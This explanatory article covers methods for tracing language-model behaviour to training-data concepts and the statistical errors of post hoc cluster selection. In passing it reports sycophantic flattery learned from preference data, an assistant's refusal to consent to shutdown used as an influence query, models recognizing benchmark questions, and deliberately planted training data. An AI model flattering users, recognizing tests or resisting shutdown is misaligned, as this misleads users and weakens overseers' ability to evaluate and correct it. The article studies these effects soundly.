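# Post hoc clustering and labeling errors in concept-level attribution

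## Tracing a model's behavior to concepts in its training data

Concept-level attribution explains a machine-learning model's behavior by naming a kind of training data that produced it. For instance, a developer whose chatbot has begun to flatter users may learn that the cause is "answers that praise weak writing". Older methods return a list of individual examples, and the developer has to work out what they have in common. A concept-level explanation consists of a group of similar examples and a short label. It can mislead if the examples were grouped by writing style rather than content, if the label misdescribes the group, or if the analyst picked the group out of thousands only after seeing the behavior.

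Most of this work concerns large language models, which learn in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

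Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective of pretraining and applies it to example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference fine-tuning, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. For one pair, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_c)-g(y_r)]\big),\qquad g(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The quantity $g(y)$ measures how much likelier an answer $y$ has become: $p(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to it after the prompt, and $p_0(y)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy from before DPO. The number $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from that copy, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer toward the chosen one.

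The formula doesn't specify which difference between the two answers matters. If chosen answers are more accurate and also longer, the model can learn accuracy, length or both. In Dolci, the preference dataset behind the open Olmo 3 models, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones, according to Lambert, so the training signal includes every habit that separates the two models. *Predictive Data Debugging*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own method, reports that the dataset has about 260,000 pairs. That is too many for anyone to read closely, which is why there is interest in automatic ways of tracing a behavior to its source.

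### Influence functions

Training data attribution is the estimation of which training data made a model behave as it does. The direct way is to remove one example, train again and see what changed, but this takes one training run per example. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the outcome without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The derivation gives one training example $z_m$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss and follows the best-fitting parameters as they move:

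$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)$$

The influence of $z_m$ on some measurable behavior $f$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\epsilon$ departs from zero:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and $\theta^\star$ for their values after training. The loss $\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts the example. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists the rate of change as each parameter increases. The Hessian, $H$, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss over all $N$ examples and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movement in directions where the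 loss rises steeply, which are the directions that the rest of the data constrain. The sign $\top$ indicates a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Multiplying the score by $-1/N$ estimates the effect of deleting the example.

Usually $f$ is the loss on one test answer. A negative score then means that more weight on $z_m$ makes the answer more likely, though many implementations flip the sign so that supporting examples get high scores. Without $H$, the formula compares two gradients, and an example scores as influential when training on it moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the test answer more likely.

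The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best solution, but neural networks usually have many, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced $H$ with an approximation that always has an inverse, though the result then holds only for small changes near the trained parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings and pointed out that changing a model's parameters need not change its behavior.

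More recent evidence from fine-tuning is better. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. Training without the most influential 20% of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing a random 20% barely changed it. The influence scores therefore help identify which examples cause misalignment. But most of the misalignment remained, and training on low-influence examples alone still produced a misaligned model.

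### From single examples to concepts

A small invented dataset makes the next difficulty easier to see. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model on these twelve examples.

| No. | Prompt | Answer in the training data | Endorses something false or weak | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clumsy poem about rain | Calls it a masterpiece | yes | yes |
| 2 | A plan to sell umbrellas in a desert | Calls it brilliant | yes | yes |
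| 3 | A claim that the Sun circles the Earth | Agrees warmly | yes | yes |
| 4 | A claim that 7 × 8 is 54 | Agrees flatly | yes | no |
| 5 | A claim that whales are fish | Agrees flatly | yes | no |
| 6 | A claim that Sydney is Australia's capital | Corrects it to Canberra | no | no |
| 7 | An essay with a gap in its argument | Points out the gap | no | no |
| 8 | A question about what penguins eat | Lists fish, krill and squid | no | no |
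| 9 | A question about how high eagles fly | Gives a height | no | no |
| 10 | A request for a birthday card | Writes cheerful wishes | no | yes |
| 11 | A request to cheer on a team | Writes a chant | no | yes |
| 12 | A request for a pancake recipe | Lists the steps | no | no |

After the model is trained, a user says that penguins can fly, and the model agrees. The likely cause is the pattern of endorsement in examples 1 to 5. But an attribution method queried with only this exchange may rank examples 8 and 9 highest, because they contain the words "penguins" and "fly".

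Real models show the same bias toward shared words. Grosse and colleagues used an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down as a query. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little or no connection to it in meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few words with the query and dealt with loneliness, survival and the wish to keep living. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also reports heavy token overlap in a small model, using a different way of computing influence. The problem may therefore shrink with scale, at least for some queries.

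Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled check in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences that support a given fact, then examined what influence functions retrieved for facts that only the full model had learned. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned just one of the two entities in the fact (only Paris, say, for the fact that Paris is the capital of France), and 19% mentioned both. A sentence that names only Paris may still have influenced the answer, since frequent mentions of a city can make it a likelier answer. But the score alone does not show whether the model learned anything about France from that sentence.

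Even with better scores, someone would still have to read the top-ranked examples and guess what they have in common. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) notes that such readings vary between people and miss patterns. The top examples may also be a poor sample, because influence tends to spread over many sequences, as Grosse and colleagues observed. If a behavior has many weak causes, the description needs to cover all of them.

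### Embeddings, features and probes

One way to get such a description is to group the data by similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, with similar texts placed close together. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby embeddings. K-means, for example, places a fixed number of centers among the embeddings, assigns each text to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its texts' embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. On the invented dataset, it might return an animal cluster (5, 8 and 9) and an excited one (1, 2, 3, 10 and 11). Each text belongs to only one cluster, so example 5 can count as a text about animals or as a case of false agreement, but not both. Goodfire makes the related objection that an embedding packs every aspect of a text into one vector.

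Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to pull these aspects apart. While a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few parts,

$$a\approx b+\sum_i s_i\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $s_i$ is the strength with which that feature is active. The SAE has many thousands of features, and its training pushes almost all the strengths to zero on any given token. Example 5 could activate one feature for animals and another for confirming what the user said, and so belong to two groups at once.

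Kowal and colleagues grouped training data this way, assigning an example to a feature's group when the feature's activation on it exceeded 0.1. They used features from an SAE for a Gemma 3 model to explain the behavior of Qwen2.5-7B, so the groups reflect distinctions in Gemma's representations. They do not claim that SAEs are the best way to cluster a dataset. A large SAE can also be too fine-grained. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) had to cluster the features themselves because a single recognizable behavior often spanned several narrow features.

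Clusters and features come without names, so a language model usually reads some of the texts in a cluster, or some on which a feature is active, and writes a short label.

A probe works in the opposite order. The analyst first names a trait, then collects texts that show it and texts that do not, and fits a direction in the activations that separates them. The simplest method subtracts the average activation of the texts without the trait from that of the texts with it. With examples 3, 4 and 5 on one side and 6 on the other, the result would be a rough direction for "agrees with a false claim". *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), an early work combining probes with attribution, describes fitting a probe to a hidden layer of an image classifier and then tracing the probe's predictions back to training images. Fixing the concept before attribution begins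 leaves less room for choosing a flattering one afterwards, but the probe can find only what the analyst thought to look for.

### Concept Influence and its shortcuts

Kowal and colleagues put such directions into the influence formula. Let $v$ be a concept direction, from a probe or an SAE, at some layer of the model, and let $a(x)$ be the activations there for a text $x$. The concept's activation is the dot product $f_v(x)=v^\top a(x)$. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of this activation:

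$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z)$$

The paper omits the minus sign from the formula. With the minus sign, a positive score means that more weight on $z$ strengthens the concept. In the penguin case, the score would measure how much each example strengthens "agrees with a false claim". The words "penguins" and "fly" would affect the score less, but they would still have some effect because the formula includes a test text $x_{\text{test}}$. In the experiments, the test texts were the fine-tuned model's answers that a language-model judge had rated highest for the trait.

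Kowal and colleagues describe a model's violent answer to a query about revenge, which also touched on identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They report that ordinary influence functions gave the top ranks to features with labels such as legal terms and tax relief, whereas Concept Influence brought up historical oppression, criminality and societal critique. The second set sounds closer to the behavior, but its usefulness depends on whether the labels are right and whether data of that kind caused the answer.

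The gradients are expensive to compute, and the paper derives two cheaper scores by dropping terms.

The first simplification replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of two gradients. This discards the curvature of the training loss, which was the formula's only information about the rest of the dataset.

Next, the chain rule splits each gradient into a part inside the chosen layer and a part that connects the layer to the parameters. The score becomes $-v^\top M\,\nabla_a\mathcal{L}(z)$, where $\nabla_a\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and $M$ describes how a parameter change caused by the training example carries over to the test text. Setting $M$ to the identity as well gives $-v^\top\nabla_a\mathcal{L}(z)$. This formula no longer depends on the test text, so every query about the same concept returns the same ranking.

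The remaining slope points away from the activations that would fit the training answer better. Kowal and colleagues replace it with a difference that needs no gradient at all:

$$v^\top\left[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\right]$$

where $y$ is the training answer to prompt $x$ and $y'$ is the answer that the model gives on its own before fine-tuning. This is the projection difference, a score already in use in work on "persona vectors", directions for character traits. The substitution is a plausible approximation and not an exact step, because the distance between two activations need not match the slope of the loss.

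The simplest score, which the paper calls the vector filter, leaves out $y'$ and is the dot product $v^\top a(x,y)$. It ignores how the model would already respond. Suppose that examples 1 and 5 both score 3 on the direction for endorsement. Before fine-tuning, the model would have praised the clumsy poem anyway (a score of 3) but corrected the claim about whales (a score of −1). The vector filter gives both examples a 3, while the projection difference is 0 for the poem and 4 for the whales, which is consistent with the model having something new to learn only from the whale example.

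| Method | Score | What it leaves out | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | $-\nabla_\theta f_v^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ | Effects beyond small changes near the trained parameters | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | $v^\top[a(x,y)-a(x,y')]$ | Also the curvature, the test text and the route through the parameters | 142 |
| Vector filter | $v^\top a(x,y)$ | Also the model's own answer | 57 |

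Kowal and colleagues reported these times, and their figure for Concept Influence excludes the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. In their filtering experiments, the shortcuts often performed about as well as the full method but became unreliable when the fine-tuning data was very different from the test questions.

The biggest drawback of the two shortcuts is that they don't estimate the counterfactual effect of removing an example, which influence functions at least approximate. They measure how strongly an example expresses a concept. If the model can learn the same thing from example 4 or example 5, deleting either one may change nothing, yet both keep their high scores. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods that use gradients, internal activations, embeddings or word overlap, and found that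 agreement between these families was low and varied with the task. An analyst who switches from gradients to activations for speed may therefore get a different explanation.

### Group, name, blame

Whatever the method, a concept explanation takes three steps: group the data, name the groups, and blame one of them for the behavior. Bhalla and colleagues carried out all three on Dolci. They clustered SAE features that tend to be active on the same prompts, and separately clustered features whose activity differs in similar ways between chosen and rejected answers. GPT-5-mini wrote the labels. To link a prompt cluster $k$ to an answer cluster $m$, they took the difference between two averages,

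$$D(k,m)=\bar{u}_{\text{in}}-\bar{u}_{\text{out}}$$

where $u$ measures, for one pair, how much more strongly the features in $m$ are active on the chosen answer than on the rejected one. The average $\bar{u}_{\text{in}}$ covers the pairs whose prompts express cluster $k$ most strongly, and $\bar{u}_{\text{out}}$ covers all the other pairs. A large positive value suggests that the data reward $m$ in the context of $k$. One could read off, for instance, that they reward refusal on dangerous requests, or that they reward it on harmless ones. Here the ranking served as a forecast of what DPO would teach. Often the order is reversed, and the search for a cluster starts from a behavior that somebody has already noticed.

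Errors can occur at each step. Grouping fails when examples are close because of a surface property (wording, format, length, language or source) rather than their meaning. In the invented dataset, examples 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11 fall into one cluster because they share exclamation marks, which are easy to detect. The causal content is the property that would alter the behavior after retraining if it alone were changed. Here, that property is endorsement of something false or weak, which examples 1 to 5 share.

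A language model shown only examples 1, 2 and 3 will probably label the cluster "flattering the user". That label is wrong for the birthday card and the chant, but a reader who sees only the label can't tell.

The analyst then has to choose a cluster to explain the behavior. Someone who already knows that the model gave in about penguins will find "flattering the user" more convincing than "animals" or "recipes", and may report it for that reason alone. This is post hoc selection, which means choosing a cluster or feature after seeing the behavior it is meant to explain. Twelve examples yield only a few clusters, but an SAE has thousands of features, and some of their labels will seem to fit almost any behavior.

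A retraining test removes or changes the data identified as the cause of a behavior, retrains the model and measures that behavior. Researchers usually compare the result with that of a model retrained after removing an equal amount of randomly chosen data. In the invented case, the test would mean deleting examples 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11. If the retrained model still agreed that penguins can fly, the next possible cause to test would be the flat agreement in examples 4 and 5, which were not in the cluster originally identified as the cause.

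## Choosing clusters or features after seeing the behavior

Suppose a developer scores thousands of clusters against a behavior and reports the one with the highest score. The score $S_k$ of cluster $k$ depends on the training data and on measurements of the behavior. The selection is post hoc if it is based on those measurements, so that a different behavior or slightly different test questions could have led the developer to report a different cluster.

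Searching for a cluster or feature after seeing the behavior is reasonable, and often there is no other way to begin. But it is a mistake to judge the highest score as if only one candidate had been tested, because some candidate will always score highest, even when none is related to the behavior.

### Related errors

Double dipping depends on whether data are reused, not on the order of events. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, define it as using one dataset both to select what to analyze and to analyze the selection. They object to it whenever the selection alone can bias the result even when no effect exists. Selecting a brain region by its anatomy is therefore harmless, but selecting it by its response and then testing that response in the same data is circular.

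An analyst who picks a cluster using half of the data and tests it on the other half has selected post hoc without double dipping. Double dipping can also occur without post hoc selection, as when someone clusters a dataset and then uses the same data to test whether two of the clusters differ, with no model behavior involved.

In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr introduced the term HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known," for presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as though it had come before them. Researchers might write that they suspected flattering data from the start, when they actually found that cluster at the top of a list. Admitting the true order corrects this reporting error, but the top cluster's score remains just as inflated.

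The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a subtler problem they called the garden of forking paths. An analyst who runs only one analysis may still get an inflated result, because different data would have prompted a different analysis. For example, someone who sees that a model flatters users mostly in short answers, and therefore clusters only the short training answers, has run one clustering but could have run many others. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers can alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they lose track of which came first.

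### The best of 25,000 unrelated clusters

Suppose a training set has 25,000 clusters, none of them related to the behavior. For each cluster, the analyst computes a z-score by subtracting the average influence score of the whole dataset from the cluster's average, then dividing by the standard error, which is the typical size of such a difference by chance alone. For unrelated clusters, the z-scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

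The p-value of a cluster is the probability that an unrelated cluster would score at least as high. By definition, 1% of unrelated clusters have a p-value below 0.01 (a z-score above 2.33), so the analyst can expect

$$25{,}000\times 0.01=250$$

clusters to pass that threshold. The highest score follows from a similar calculation. If the clusters are independent, the probability that all of them stay below $t$ is $\Phi(t)^{25{,}000}$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of the bell curve below $t$. This equals one half at $t\approx 4.0$. The best cluster therefore has a z-score near 4 and a p-value of about 0.00003, which would be very strong evidence for a cluster chosen in advance.

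If the analyst now scores the selected cluster on fresh data, the expected z-score is 0, and the score will usually fall between −2 and 2. Every cluster's true effect was zero, so the original scores were all noise, and the search picked the highest one. When a selected cluster has a real effect, its score also shrinks on fresh data, on average, though not to zero, because the search is more likely to pick clusters whose noise happened to be positive.

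The Bonferroni correction is a simple safeguard that divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For an overall error rate of 5%, each cluster needs a p-value below $0.05/25{,}000=0.000002$, or a z-score above 4.6. The highest z-score among unrelated clusters is typically below this.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how large the distortion can be in a real analysis. They scanned people who judged whether pictures were animate or inanimate, or whether they were pleasant or unpleasant. They first used all the scans to select voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently between any two conditions. They then split the scans, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of picture and the task with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

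The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of picture fell only to about 75% and remained significant. So one of the two findings was real, but the researchers could not have determined which one from the original analysis. The train-test split came too late, because the test runs had already influenced which voxels were selected.

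This was common at the time. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one such analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of these papers were wrong, since the distortion may be small or affect only a side result.

### Groups that exist only because of the clustering

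Fresh data exposed the false result in the example with 25,000 clusters, but there is another form of double dipping that it does not expose.

Draw 100 numbers from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and split them at the median. K-means with two centers does roughly the same thing to such data. The averages of the two halves lie about 1.60 apart, while the standard deviation within each half is only about 0.60. An ordinary t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

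$$t=\frac{1.60}{0.60\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}}}\approx 13$$

For groups fixed in advance, a $t$ above 2 would be significant at the 5% level. Here $t$ is 13 even though the two groups are halves of a single bell curve. More data makes the problem worse, because $t$ grows with the square root of the sample size and reaches about 130 for 10,000 numbers. If the analyst draws 100 new numbers and assigns each to the closer of the two averages, $t$ is again about 13, because the assignment again separates low numbers from high ones.

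In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed both failures in simulations. They generated 2,000 datasets of 100 points with no group structure, clustered each one and applied a standard test for a difference between cluster averages. The test rejected the hypothesis of equal averages far too often. It also did so when they clustered one part of the data, assigned the remaining points to those clusters and tested only those points.

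Their solution changes the question behind the p-value. The ordinary test asks how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Theirs restricts the comparison to datasets from which the algorithm would have produced the same two clusters:

$$p=P\big(\text{distance}\ge d_{\text{obs}}\;\big|\;\text{the algorithm returns these two clusters}\big)$$

To calculate this, they move the two clusters toward or away from each other, leave everything else in place, and note at which distances the algorithm still returns both. In one of their examples, the cluster averages are 4 units apart, and the algorithm recovers the clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. They then calculate how often chance produces a distance of 4 or more when the distance must be at least 2.8. A distance of 4 is much less surprising under that restriction than when any distance from 0 upward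 is possible.

The method assumes that the points are independent and that their noise is normally distributed with equal variance in every direction. Embeddings of training texts are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions, because many of the texts share a template or a source. The method can also miss real differences, because it conditions on more than the clusters to make the calculation feasible. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) extends the approach to test whether a single variable separates two clusters. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) extends it by adding randomness to the clustering to detect more real differences, and refers to a related test for k-means.

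In concept-level attribution, the risk from post hoc clustering depends on the claim. Suppose an analyst clusters answers by their embeddings and then reports that one cluster is significantly more flattering than another. If the embeddings encode flattery, the clustering may have created that difference by splitting a continuous range in two, and holding out some of the answers will not help. A claim that links a cluster to something outside the embeddings, such as the behavior of a model trained on the data, does not have this problem. If such a link arose by chance, fresh measurements can reveal it, as they did with the 25,000 clusters.

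### How the number of candidates grows

The number of clusters usually understates the number of chances to find something, because the analyst has to make several technical choices before computing any scores, and each alternative setting produces new candidates.

| Choice | How it adds chances of a false hit |
|---|---|
| Number of clusters | Every new number redraws the boundaries. Smaller clusters also have noisier averages, so more of them look extreme. |
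| Embedding model | Each model places different texts close together and so offers different groups. |
| Layer | An SAE trained on another layer has its own features and its own labels. |
| Threshold | A higher or lower cutoff for counting a feature as active moves borderline examples out of its group or into it. |
| Which top feature to show | The analyst can pass over the top feature and report the fourth because its label fits better. |

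An analyst who tries four layers, five thresholds and three versions of the score has run 60 analyses. If each covers 25,000 unrelated features, there are 1.5 million candidates. If they were all independent, the best z-score would typically be about 4.9, and the chance that at least one exceeded 4.6, the threshold corrected for 25,000 tests, would be about 95%. In practice the analyses overlap, so the chance is lower, but the correction no longer keeps the error rate at 5% if the report leaves out the other 59 analyses.

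An analyst can choose which feature to show without further computation and without leaving a record of the choice. Suppose one label in ten would seem to the analyst like a plausible explanation of the behavior. Then the chance that at least one of the 20 highest-scoring unrelated features has such a label is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

Splitting the behavior into subgroups also adds chances of a false finding. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons whose average activity does not change after a manipulation. The researchers then group the neurons by their earlier activity and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones less so. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because unusually low measurements tend to be followed by higher ones, and unusually high ones by lower ones. The same could happen if someone found that DPO left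 flattery unchanged on average, then looked separately at the prompts on which the model had flattered least before training.

### A case with safeguards: the search through Dolci

Bhalla and colleagues took several precautions against circularity in their analysis of the Dolci preference data, so it is a good test of how much such precautions achieve. They built two pipelines. The prompt-first pipeline, whose score appears in the previous section, starts from a kind of prompt and compares the chosen and rejected answers to it. The feature-first pipeline starts from a concept in the answers and searches the dataset for places where the preferences reward it. It has five steps.

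1. Group the SAE features that tend to be active on the same texts. This gave 814 feature clusters.
2. For each pair of answers, add up how often the features in each cluster are active in the chosen answer and in the rejected answer. The sum shows which concepts appear in the pair, regardless of the side.
3. Set aside the 5% of pairs with the least activity and cluster the remaining 246,849 by these sums. K-means produced 512 data clusters, with between 28 and 2,025 pairs each and a median of 401.
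4. For each pair and feature cluster, compute a signed score $u$ between −1 and 1. It is positive if more of the features are active in the chosen answer than in the rejected one.
5. For every combination of a data cluster and a feature cluster, compare the average $u$ inside the data cluster with the average outside it, and rank the combinations.

Step 2 uses sums to prevent double dipping. If the researchers had clustered the pairs by $u$, k-means would have grouped pairs in which, for example, the chosen answer refuses more often than the rejected one. A test would then have found that the preferences in this cluster favor refusal, repeating the problem with the median split. With sums, a pair whose chosen answer refuses and a pair whose rejected answer refuses can land in the same cluster, so the clustering doesn't decide in advance which side the preferences favor.

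However, this does not guarantee independence. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that selecting on the sum of two measurements can bias a test of their difference if one of them is noisier. For measurements $c$ (chosen) and $r$ (rejected),

$$\text{Cov}(c+r,\;c-r)=\text{Var}(c)-\text{Var}(r)$$

which is zero only if both vary equally. In Dolci, the two sides often come from models of very different size. If a feature's frequency varies more among rejected answers, pairs with a high sum will tend to be pairs with an unusually high rejected side, and a concept may look disfavored in the very cluster that it defines. Comparing with the pairs outside the cluster would not remove this bias, because nothing selected those pairs for a high sum. It may be small, and comparing the two variances would show whether it matters.

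Step 5 uses Welch's statistic, which allows the two groups to differ in size and spread:

$$z=\frac{\bar u_{\text{in}}-\bar u_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}}+s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs in each group and $s$ is the standard deviation of $u$. The comparison with the outside average matters because chosen answers may be longer throughout the dataset, which would make many features look favored everywhere. In an invented example, a data cluster of 401 pairs has an average $u$ of 0.06, the outside average is 0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.3 in both groups, so $z$ is about 3.3.

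The formula treats the pairs as independent, and Bhalla and colleagues warn that this may overstate the evidence when pairs share topics, templates or sources. If the 401 pairs in the example came from 20 templates, and the pairs from each template were nearly identical, the cluster would contain about 20 independent observations and $z$ would drop to about 0.7. Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for the error of treating related observations as independent. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36%.

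The search also covers many combinations, up to 416,768 from 814 feature clusters and 512 data clusters. Bhalla and colleagues hide combinations with fewer than 10 features or 25 pairs. They also apply a split-half check, which keeps a combination only if its effect has the same sign in the odd and even rows of the dataset. But two unrelated numbers have the same sign half the time, so if none of the combinations reflected anything real, up to about 208,000 would still pass this check.

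The default ranking is stricter than the check because it orders combinations by the smaller of their two half-effects, so a result has to be large in both halves to reach the top. But if all 416,768 combinations were independent and had no real effect, the best one would still typically reach about 3 standard errors in the same direction in both halves. Small data clusters are also more likely to rank high by chance, because the ranking ignores standard errors and averages over 14 pairs fluctuate more than averages over 200. And if near-copies of a text occur in both odd and even rows, chance fluctuations in the first half recur in the second.

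The top results may still be true. A dataset whose two sides come from different models surely contains many real differences, and Bhalla and colleagues present the combinations as candidate hypotheses. In one sense the results need no significance test, because the researchers counted nearly the whole dataset, so a difference in it is a fact about the data on which DPO trains. It is still uncertain whether the model will learn that difference.

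### What the forecasts validate

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers to Dolci prompts from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, once after SFT and once after DPO, and compared the observed changes in features with the predicted ones. The feature-first predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.9, meaning that they accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes. The prompt-first predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.58.

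This is good evidence that preference data can forecast the broad effects of DPO, because the predictions came from the data alone and training could have contradicted them. The evidence is much weaker for a single named cluster.

An $R^2$ summarizes many clusters, and a few large changes can dominate it. If $R^2$ is 0.9, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32 times the standard deviation of the observed changes. As an illustration, if the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for all clusters, a cluster with a predicted change of 0.3 standard deviations would move in the opposite direction about 17% of the time. With an $R^2$ of 0.58, the typical error is 0.65 standard deviations, and the cluster would move in the opposite direction about 32% of the time. Predictions for the top-ranked combinations may be less accurate than the average suggests, because the search favors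 combinations whose effects are overestimated.

The feature-first comparison also tests whether a concept becomes more common in the model's answers, but it doesn't identify which group of training pairs caused the change. A decline in refusals could come from one data cluster, from fifty, or from a general difference between the two models that wrote the answers. The prompt-first pipeline is more specific but less accurate. Bhalla and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy partly to the rarity of its clusters, many of which contain about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. Finally, both the predictions and the observations consist of feature activity, so the comparison would give the same result even if every label were wrong.

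The tests of individual findings are more relevant to a user of such a tool. Bhalla and colleagues picked four behaviors that the prompt-first pipeline had found: flattering replies to physics speculation, questionable fan fiction, recognizing which benchmark a question comes from, and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. For the first two, they wrote new prompts and had GPT-5.5 rate the answers. DPO increased all four behaviors, so the forecasts were right about direction. They then tried to prevent each behavior by changing the data or the training, and reported the best of several methods. Only the reduction in links was statistically significant, even though picking the best result biases the test toward success.

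They attribute the failures to each behavior being entangled with broader concepts. The cluster may instead have been only a minor cause. For fan fiction, DPO still increased the behavior somewhat after they removed the matching examples, and they later found a much larger cluster of such stories in the SFT data. The pipeline had found a real pattern and predicted the direction of the change, but the cluster it identified explained at most part of that change.

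Goodfire reports that its researchers expected DPO to increase sycophancy in general, saw almost no overall change in their evaluations, and then found an increase on pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics questions. The training data contained a matching cluster, and the new prompts showed the same tendency, so the increase is more than a chance result in one subgroup. But a reader who hears only about physics cannot know how many other topics showed no increase.

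Goodfire's strongest check uses a known cause. The researchers planted answers about goblins in about 5% of the data, and the model then brought up goblins in about half of its responses. They report that the pipeline could identify and remove the problem. In the paper's version of this experiment, the direction used for the removal came from separate examples written to show the trait, so the experiment tests whether researchers can suppress a known behavior more than whether a search would find an unknown one. The planted trait was also about 50 times as common as a typical prompt cluster.

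### Confirming a finding on new data

The usual defense of post hoc selection is that exploration and confirmation are separate. Analysts may look through as many clusters as they like, however they like, provided that the final test uses data that played no part in the search. *Position* (2025) argues that exploration is where SAEs are useful, because other methods work at least as well when the concept is already known but are less suited to listing concepts nobody has thought of.

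Sometimes an effect is so large that selection hardly matters. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from Grok-4 with those of nine other models on 1,000 prompts. It ranked about 61,500 features by how much more often they were active for Grok-4, then used a language model to check the leading hypotheses on every answer. It found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often, by 20 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two models is at most about 2.2 points, so the largest difference expected by chance among 61,500 unrelated features would be about 9.5 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the 20-point difference. Checking the same answers again does not rule out chance for smaller differences, because it tests whether the label is right, not whether the difference would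 recur.

For smaller effects, testing on held-out data protects against mistaking noise for an effect, but the analyst can use that data only once. If the result disappoints and the analyst goes back to choose another cluster, the held-out data becomes part of the search. Splitting the data also weakens the test. A real effect with a z-score of 4 on the whole dataset has an expected z-score of only 2.8 on half of it, a considerable loss in a cluster of 260 pairs. Texts from the same template or source should stay on the same side of the split, since otherwise the held-out data partly duplicates the data used to choose the cluster.

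A more serious difficulty is that new data can confirm an association without confirming a cause. In the invented dataset of the previous section, three of the five examples that endorse something false or weak also contain exclamation marks. If a larger dataset from the same source has the same tendency, an analyst who finds an association between excited answers and endorsement in one half will find it again in the other half, however strict the test. But the model may have learned to agree with false claims from the endorsements, in which case it would have done so without the exclamation marks. Asking the same trained model new questions doesn't help either, because this measures its behavior more precisely but leaves its training data unchanged. Separating the two explanations requires changing the data and training again.

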